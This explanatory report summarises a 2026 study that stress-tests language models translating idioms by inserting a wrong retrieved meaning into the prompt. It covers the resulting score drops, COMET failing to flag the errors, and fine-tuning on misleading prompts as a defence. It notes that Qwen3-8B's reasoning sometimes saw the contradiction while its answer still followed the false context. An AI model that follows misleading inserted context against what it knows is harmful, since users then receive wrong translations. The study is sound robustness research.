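No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a large language model on adversarially altered source sentences and measured the effect on ordinary translation. The closest work concerns misleading context. Some systems look up an idiom's meaning and add it to the prompt, and what they retrieve can be wrong.

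*Exposing the Cracks* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with idioms in ten language pairs. For example, the Finnish phrase "kankkulan kaivoon" means "down the drain", but a misleading prompt gives its meaning as "to good use". Another language model, GPT-4o mini, scored how well each translation conveyed the idiom's meaning, from 0 to 3. Its scores agreed well with those of three linguists.

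Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, scored an average of 1.2 without any added meaning, 2.3 with the correct meaning and 0.8 with the opposite one. Reasoning before answering made a similar model, Qwen3-8B, more vulnerable, lowering its score with the opposite meaning from 0.8 to 0.4. Its reasoning sometimes mentioned the contradiction, but its answer still followed the prompt.

The neural metric COMET did not detect this problem. Adding the opposite meaning raised Qwen2.5-7B's average COMET score slightly, from 65.3 to 66.4. A newer metric is therefore not always more reliable than BLEU, at least when the error is confined to one phrase.

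Sun and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on prompts that gave the opposite meaning, paired with correct translations. This resembles adversarial training, although they did not choose the misleading text to raise Qwen2.5-7B's loss. The table shows the scores for idioms translated into English.

| Fine-tuned on | French: no context | French: correct | French: opposite | Japanese: no context | Japanese: correct | Japanese: opposite |
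|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Examples without context | 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Equal parts none, correct and opposite | 1.9 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| One part none, two parts opposite | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

Training on misleading context made the model much harder to mislead, but also less likely to use correct information. Including correct meanings in the training data reduced the second effect only slightly. When the prompt contained no added meaning, which is the closest case to ordinary translation, training on misleading examples was no better than fine-tuning on the same number of examples without context.
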